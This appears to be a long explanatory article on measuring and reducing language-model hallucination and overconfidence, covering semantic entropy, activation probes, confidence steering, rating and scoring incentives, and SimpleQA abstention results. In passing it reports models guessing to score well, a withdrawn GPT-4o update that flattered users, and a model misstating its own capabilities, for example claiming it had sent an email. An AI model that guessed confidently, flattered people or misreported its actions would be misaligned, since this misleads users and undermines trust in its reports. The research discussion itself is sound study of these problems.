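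### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Semantic entropy doesn't require special training or asking the model whether its answer is correct. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it more widely. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread. It is zero when one possibility has all the probability, and $\ln n$ when $n$ possibilities share it equally.

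1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a particular question. An answer that fits no existing group starts a new one.
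3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

For a question $x$, with $s$ for an answer and $c$ for a group of answers that share a meaning, the formula is:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

A simpler version replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

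Suppose the library's generator answers the question about the chewed book ten times, and every reply says in different words that the visitor pays for a new copy. Asked for an obscure author's birthday, it gives five different dates, each of them twice in identical words. With the simpler version, the two cases come out as follows:

| Ten samples | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
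| Ten wordings of one meaning | $\ln 10 = 2.30$ | 0 |
| Five dates, twice each | $\ln 5 = 1.61$ | $\ln 5 = 1.61$ |

Entropy over wordings ranks the consistent answer about the book as the more doubtful of the two, while semantic entropy ranks them correctly. The full version of semantic entropy can also use unequal probabilities. In the earlier example, the six replies about the chewed book had an entropy of 1.69 when treated as separate strings, but they expressed only three meanings, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.90.

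### Detection scores and blind spots

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and mathematical word problems, and the answers were about a sentence long. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the methods ranked right answers above wrong ones with these AUROC scores:

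| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The classifier, which was similar to P(IK) but simpler, needed training questions with known answers, and it performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may perform closer to semantic entropy on more capable models.

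The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. If a model repeats the same misconception in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such errors, which is why critics object that it measures how consistent the model's answers are.

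The method can also flag a correct answer. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different meanings because the year doesn't entail the exact date, so the method predicted a confabulation even though the answer was right.

Measuring semantic entropy takes more steps for long replies, because two good biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They used a language model to split each biography into claims and to write, for each claim, six questions it could answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times without seeing the claim, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions. Of the 150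 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) did, and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, when a system rejected more than the most doubtful fifth of the claims, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest.

This sampling takes a lot of computation. Generating ten extra answers multiplies the work of writing a short reply by about eleven. If all ten have the same meaning, grouping them takes nine comparisons, each in two directions, for a total of 18 entailment checks. If all ten differ, it takes up to 90. A biography with seven claims requires 126 extra answers, plus the questions and the checks.

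*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear classifier to predict from a model's activations whether semantic entropy would be high. The developer has to sample answers to the training questions but doesn't need to know which are correct. After training, the classifier needs no repeated sampling, and one version uses activations from before the model has written anything. This takes much less compute than measuring semantic entropy directly, but the classifier can only approximate semantic entropy and shares its weaknesses.

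### Probes for true and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe to predict correctness itself. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their method. They fed true and false statements to two models with about 7 billion parameters, OPT and Llama 2, and recorded the activations at five of the 32 layers, the successive stages of the network. For each of these layers, they trained a small neural network to estimate from the activations the probability that the statement was true. They trained the probe on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

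The probe was highly accurate, but its training statements were all affirmative. *Truth is Universal* (2024) cites a test by Levinstein and Herrmann in which the probe failed on negated statements. A probe that works on "Paris is the capital of France" should also work on "Paris is not the capital of France", since judging either statement requires the same knowledge. The failure suggests that the probe had learned something correlated with truth in its training data rather than truth in general. A correctness probe therefore needs testing on differently worded statements as well as new topics.

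Researchers still use the method. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions by joining the question to each option in turn. The probe scores the activations at the last token, and the highest-scoring option becomes the prediction.

### Features for familiar names

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by altering the activations and seeing how the reply changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and many of these features respond to one recognisable thing.

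Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, then picked the features whose difference held up best across all four subjects.

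One feature responded to real names, such as LeBron James, "Yellow Submarine" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another responded to invented ones, such as the player Wilson Brown, "Turquoise Submarine" and the film *20 Angry Men*. The clearest features were in the middle layers. The features that responded to unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

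To alter a feature, the researchers added a multiple of its direction to the activations:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ stands for the activations, $\mathbf{d}$ for the feature's direction and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push. In the 2-billion-parameter chat model, strengthening the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% on questions about unknown names in all four subjects. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown instead of refusing. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of the network could produce the unknown-name direction, refusals fell substantially.

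The unknown-name feature appears to interfere with recall. Certain parts of the network attend to the name and copy facts about it to the place where the answer will begin. Strengthening the feature made them attend less to the name, even a famous one. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features they found controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that post-training used a mechanism that already existed.

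These results are good evidence that the model uses the signal, though the interventions were about twice the size of the activations and had weaker effects in the larger models. Refusing to answer is also different from reporting doubt. When the researchers asked the small model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, its answers still leaned towards "yes", and altering the features changed this only slightly.

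Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, but it can fail because recognising a name is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the fact in question. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar names and answers suppress them. If the user asks what sport Michael Batkin plays, the model doesn't recognise the name, so nothing suppresses the refusal. Artificially activating the familiar-name features makes the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. The model can make a similar mistake without this intervention. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. The familiar-name features were weakly active because the model recognised him, although it couldn't confidently recall any of his papers. Suppressing those features strongly enough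 made the model refuse.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers in general. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, they found one with an AUROC of 0.732 on questions the model did not refuse. In ordinary text, this feature activates on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

### Making stated confidence follow the probe

If the activations contain an estimate of accuracy, a developer could try to make the model's stated confidence match it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tried this on versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As noted earlier, they had found that the direction in the activations that tracks accuracy is almost perpendicular to the one that tracks stated confidence. Their remedy connects the two from outside:

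1. Ask the model each training question 50 times and record the share of correct answers.
2. Train a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers.
3. Ask the model to state its confidence under 11 different instructions, ranging from very cautious to very sure. Subtract the average activations of low-confidence replies from those of high-confidence replies to get a steering vector. Adding this vector raises the stated number, and subtracting it lowers the number.
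4. For a new question, let the probe set the target confidence. Then apply the amount of steering that produced this confidence, on average, on a separate set of questions.

Miao and Ungar have the model state its confidence and solve the problem in separate runs. They chose this design after a second comparison of the two directions in a Qwen model, this time using differences between average activations. When the model only stated its confidence, the directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). When it also solved the problem in the same reply, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suggest that working on a hard problem may inflate the model's confidence because the model treats the effort as a sign of engagement.

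They report that steering improves calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. Their results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, show a wider range:

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% | 3.4 times |

The reductions are large for all three models, but the method is less practical than it appears. Each confidence value is an average of 50 steered replies, so a single reply would be less reliable, and generating 50 would take more compute than the ten replies semantic entropy uses. The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, showing the user the probe's estimate without steering the model.

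Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is a failure to read out information that the model already has. The steering results support only part of this. A steering vector made from mathematics questions also moved stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge, though only slightly for Qwen. Vectors from base models also worked on their post-trained versions, and one could lower the post-trained Llama's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. These tests show that researchers can control stated confidence on different questions and after post-training. They don't show that the probe's estimate of accuracy carries over in the same way, and the method needs that estimate to be accurate.

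### The signals on the same questions

The studies above used different models and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the main signals on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fixed their main hypotheses and pass rules before running the study. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, after calibration, the results were:

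| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so the highest possible resolution is about 0.20. Agreement among samples reached nearly a third of that, and stated confidence reached about a sixth. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score, because it separated right answers from wrong ones better.

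The probe in this study had learned to predict whether the ten samples would disagree. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier only on the words of the question, weighted by how often they occur, much like the library's keyword classifier. They compared it with the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became informative. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, the probe did no better than the word classifier. Some of what looks like self-knowledge in the early layers may therefore reflect that certain kinds of question are hard.

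Later layers seem to add some information. At its best layer, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.88 on the factual questions, against about 0.81 for the word classifier. The gap is probably slightly overstated, because that layer was the best of 21 depths on a small set of questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe became informative only 30% to 60% of the way through the network, but it then beat the word classifier for all four models with valid results. Its best AUROCs there were modest, between 0.68 and 0.75.

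The Qwen2.5 models in this test are not reasoning models, which are post-trained to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) discusses Azaria and Mitchell's probe for reasoning models and describes a version that averages the activations over all tokens. The timing of the probe's reading matters more for these models. A probe that reads the activations before the first word may estimate how often the model fails on a type of problem, but it cannot detect a slip halfway through a particular solution.

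## The view that training and scoring teach models to guess

Probes and repeated samples can reveal doubt that a model's replies don't express. On this view, models stop expressing that doubt during post-training. Human raters prefer answers that sound sure, and most tests give no marks for "I don't know", so developers who train models to do well on both end up with models that guess.

The best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training. But that multiple-choice test covered only one model, and it measured the probabilities of single letters, which ChatGPT's users never see. A model with worse calibration may also still distinguish its more certain answers from its less certain ones. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired a similar loss of calibration in their own models by changing the temperature.

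### Calibration before and after post-training

A post-trained model has different weights from its base model, and it normally receives text in a chat format, with markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier comparisons changed both at once. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects by testing six open models on MMLU, an exam-style test, with and without the chat format.

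| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without chat format | ECE, post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
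| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 through post-training alone, and to 0.22 with the chat format. Every model also became more accurate, so the damage was to the confidence and not to the answers. The small Gemma model is the extreme case. It was right 58% of the time with an ECE of 0.42, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%. (The paper describes scoring all four options of each question, but this model's Brier score of 0.416 is higher than that method could produce at its accuracy. The figures probably cover only the chosen answer.)

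The researchers also asked for confidence in three other ways: with P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase between "very low" and "very high". In all 18 combinations of model and method, the post-trained model in its chat format had a higher ECE than its base model. But the base models were also poorly calibrated when they stated percentages, with an average ECE of 0.39, against 0.61 after post-training. This complicates the idea that post-training makes models stop expressing doubt, because the base models' doubt was visible in their letter probabilities much more than in the percentages they wrote.

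### How ratings favour an assured answer

One suspect is the use of human ratings, which usually works like this:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores should predict which answer people choose:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

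3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called PPO, adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model it started as.

Suppose the library's generator produces two answers about the chewed book. One is "The damage fee is £10" and the other is "I think the damage fee is £10, but please check with your branch." The rater doesn't know the fee and can't easily look it up, so they may choose by tone. If raters pick the confident answer in 60% of such pairs, the reward model learns to score it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

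That is a mild preference, but the third step can turn it into a strong one. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the assured answer by about 58. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would now give the assured one 98% of the time.

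By the same arithmetic, a model would learn to hedge if raters checked the facts and marked confident errors down. In 2025, Leng and colleagues studied whether real ratings have the opposite effect. According to a summary by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, they found that reward models used with PPO often favour high-confidence responses regardless of whether they are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Xiao and colleagues, who blame "preference collapse", in which optimising for people's preferences concentrates probability on one answer and neglects alternatives that may be correct.

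Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as a thumbs-up. The episode shows that ratings can change a model's manner in ways its developer didn't intend, although flattery is a different fault from overconfidence.

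### An answer presented as the model's own

The chat format made calibration slightly worse in the MMLU test. To find out why, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each post-trained model a question with one of its four options as the answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's earlier message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message.

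Confidence in the same answer was higher when it was presented as the model's own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Language models tend to agree with their users, which might have suggested the opposite result.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the options came from the user, it was between 135% and 243%.

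The researchers suggest a simple remedy: paste the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This lowered calibration error on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. Some of that gain was probably automatic, because three of every four options in the test were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would reduce the error. Their breakdown shows no clear separation between the confidence given to correct and incorrect answers. The improvement was smaller on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options.

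The percentage question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the position of the answer may not account for the whole difference. Because the researchers compared the two versions only in post-trained models, the result can't show that post-training created the bias.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Ratings may explain a model's assured tone, but Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring explains why it answers at all when it doesn't know. Tests usually give 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ marks on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under any right-or-wrong marking, some guess always has a strictly higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. A random birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but guessing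 a thousand unknown birthdays still earns nearly three marks on average.

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs $L$ marks and abstaining costs nothing, the expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > \frac{L}{1+L}$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the penalties that Kalai and colleagues use give the following:

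| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0 |

Few prominent tests penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6, so an invented answer can still score higher than an honest refusal. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but its main score is accuracy.

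This proves that guessing is the best way to score well, but not that test scores made today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They claim that developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and the version they release, and so keep selecting versions that guess. The effect is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong marks as rewards in reinforcement learning, because a lucky guess then changes the model's weights.

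The argument also explains guessing better than it explains confident tone. If the grader looks only for the amount, "Probably £10" and "£10" get the same mark, so right-or-wrong marking does not train a model to drop the word "probably".

OpenAI's own models illustrate how accuracy can hide the difference between guessing and abstaining. These are the company's 2025 results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

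| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors as the newer model. With $L = 1$, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The comparison supports the theory, but it also shows that developers can resist the incentive to guess, since OpenAI released the more cautious model while the leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

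### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests use an "open rubric," which tells the model how the test will mark errors and abstentions. For example, the model might be told that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and -3 for an error sets the same threshold.

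They first reran the comparison of the two small models. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When the prompt said that errors would not be penalized, it guessed on nearly every question and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, which put it ahead of o4-mini, which got 20.2% right. Of the answers GPT-5-mini gave by default, 43% were right. The extra guesses covered about 62% of the questions but raised accuracy by only 6 points, so roughly one in ten was right. The model had evidently been abstaining where its guesses were least reliable, which supports the idea that it can recognize when it is likely to be wrong and abstains when nothing discourages it.

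The main experiment used the two-answer consistency check described earlier, with the same four models and SimpleQA questions. With no rule stated, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who watches accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, it raised every score:

| Model | $L = 0$, no check | $L = 0$, check | $L = 1$, no check | $L = 1$, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
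| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The result at $L = 0$ is less impressive than it looks. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers, which they could have done without announcing any rule. The result at $L = 1$ is fairer evidence because the procedure stayed the same.

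Stating the rule alone raised GPT-5's score at $L = 1$ from 0.05 to 0.18. Running the check without stating the rule raised it to 0.28, so the model's two answers revealed uncertainty that the instruction alone didn't bring out.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. When a model was instructed to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, fewer than 75% of its answers were right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Scoring rules can't fully explain this, because the prompt stated the exact penalty for a wrong answer.

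Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of open rubrics. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't, as with the library visitor who mentions only the dog.

### Rewards for calibration

A developer can also put the penalty into training. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in 2025. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

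$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part is the ordinary right-or-wrong mark, and the second is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

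Both parts are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect reward by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% has no calibration error.

Log loss can't simply replace the Brier penalty either. An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores half a mark on average, but the log loss for honestly reporting 50% confidence is 0.69. The total is −0.19, so a model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which scores 0.

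With this kind of reward, unlike a fixed penalty for errors, the developer doesn't have to choose a confidence threshold in advance, because a reader or another program can apply its own to the stated number. However, it requires training questions whose answers software can check, and calibration learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, when Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate P(IK) on trivia, its estimates were far off on story completion.

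Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention two proposals that change other parts of training. Calibrated reward models, from Leng and colleagues, address the raters' bias at its source. Another method uses the base model's better-calibrated probabilities to guide the post-trained model.

### Error rates in 2026

Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that developers can reduce guessing considerably, but the figures are easy to misread. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% for the new model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported this as a fall in hallucination rate and noted that nobody had independently reproduced the figures at release.

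The launch post doesn't define the benchmark. It lists the result under alignment, and elsewhere describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The two may be the same test, since the fall from 12.2% to 4.2% is also a factor of about three. If so, the figures measure false claims about what the model can do, such as a claim that it has sent an email, and not mistakes about birthdays or library fees.

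OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines two measures of factual error, both based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. One counts responses with any error, and the other counts responses that repeat the flagged error. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. It warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates don't represent everyday use. The selection may also favor newer models, because it includes only conversations in which an earlier model had failed.

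Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, measured a hallucination rate of 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra on its own knowledge test, with both models at their highest reasoning setting. The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher. For example, if Sol got 50 of 100 questions right, it would give about 46 wrong answers and decline about 4 times. Astra would then get 54 right, give about 23 wrong answers and decline about 23 times.

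By the same definition, o4-mini's SimpleQA rate would be 99% and GPT-5-thinking-mini's 33%. This measure isolates guessing quite well, but it is of little use for judging how often a user will meet an error. For example, a model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on the last has a hallucination rate of 100%.

Progress has not been steady. The commentator thezvi's *GPT 5.5* describes a rise in overconfident answers in OpenAI's tests of that model, though OpenAI thought false positives in the grading might explain the rise. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its answers to health questions were about 12% shorter,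 which would normally reduce the chance of mistakes. Changes in post-training can evidently raise error rates within weeks, even when they are meant to make the model less flattering.

GPT-6 Astra is itself no longer OpenAI's latest model, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November.

### What abstention costs

The obvious objection is that people want answers. A model that declines half of its questions is less useful than one that tries, and some of the answers it withholds would have been right. This objection is stronger when more correct answers are lost for each error avoided. If abstaining loses $a$ correct answers and avoids $b$ wrong ones, it is worthwhile whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than $a/b$ times the value of a correct one.

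The SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues allow this calculation. The first four rows show the effect of the consistency check with no rule stated. The last row compares GPT-5-mini's default behaviour with its behaviour when told to guess.

| Model | Correct answers lost, per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided, per 100 questions | Abstaining pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
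| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 56 | 0.10 |

The objection is weak for SimpleQA questions. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, abstaining is worthwhile if a wrong answer does a little more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. But SimpleQA covers obscure facts, which most models often get wrong. If a model got 950 of 1,000 everyday questions right, a check that removed a seventh of its correct answers and two thirds of its wrong ones would discard 136 correct answers to avoid 33 errors. That would be worthwhile only if an error did more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In practice the check would probably discard fewer correct answers on easy questions, since the model's two answers would agree more often. Still, an assistant that is cautious enough for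 obscure facts could be tiresome to use for everyday questions.

The harm an error does also varies from one question to the next. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little damage, with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. No single penalty suits both errors, and a model given only the question can misjudge the stakes.

A model can also answer only the part of a question it knows. The library's generator could tell the visitor that the borrower has to pay for the damage and that the branch can confirm the amount. Both claims are true, and the reply is more useful than a refusal or an invented £10. A marking scheme with only "correct", "wrong" and "abstained" doesn't classify such a reply well. Kalai and colleagues chose those three categories for simplicity, and say that tests should eventually handle hedged answers too, such as "I would guess".

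## Whether the internal signal tracks truth or only self-agreement

Rewarding "I don't know" helps only if an internal signal marks the model's wrong answers as doubtful. That signal may be missing for a falsehood the model has learned firmly. The model repeats the falsehood every time, so any measure based on agreement among its answers shows high confidence.

Suppose someone asks a generator three questions, ten times each. One is about the birthday of an obscure author, which the generator never learned. Another is about how long a goldfish's memory lasts. It lasts for months, but the generator learned from many web pages the common misconception that it lasts three seconds.

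| Question | Ten answers | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was the author born? | One date three times, another twice, five others once each | 30% | 1.83 | No |
| How long does a goldfish remember things? | "Three seconds" ten times | 100% | 0 | No |
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" ten times | 100% | 0 | Yes |

A developer can filter out the invented birthday by rejecting every answer with a semantic entropy above 1. But the goldfish answer has the same score as "Paris", so any threshold that rejects the goldfish answer also rejects "Paris".

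Farquhar and colleagues accept that semantic entropy cannot distinguish a false answer the model gives consistently from a true one. Researchers disagree about whether anything else in the model, such as its activations, differs between the two cases.

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this on science and trivia questions. They took the answer each model gave under greedy decoding and sampled 15 more. If all 16 had the same meaning and the answer was wrong, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested how well each method separated correct answers from consistent errors, and from an equal number of errors that varied between samples. These are the average AUROC scores for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, calculated from the paper's results:

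| Method | Consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy fails to separate consistent errors from correct answers almost by definition, since errors chosen for their agreement have an entropy close to zero and correct answers can't have less than zero. The probe results are more informative, because a probe trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse, still did much better than chance on consistent errors. The probe can't simply have been using agreement in reverse, since reversing semantic entropy would give an average of only 0.54. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about correctness that agreement lacks.

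That information may not be specific to the model that wrote the answer. Tan and colleagues also gave the answers to other models and trained probes on their activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors in science, a probe on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 0.813, and one on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 0.874. Much of the signal could be an estimate of how plausible the answer is, which any reasonably capable model computes when it reads the question and the answer.

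Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) report evidence on both sides in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes recognised questions that had drawn more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Widely varying answers are evidently much easier to detect from the activations than a consistent mistake.

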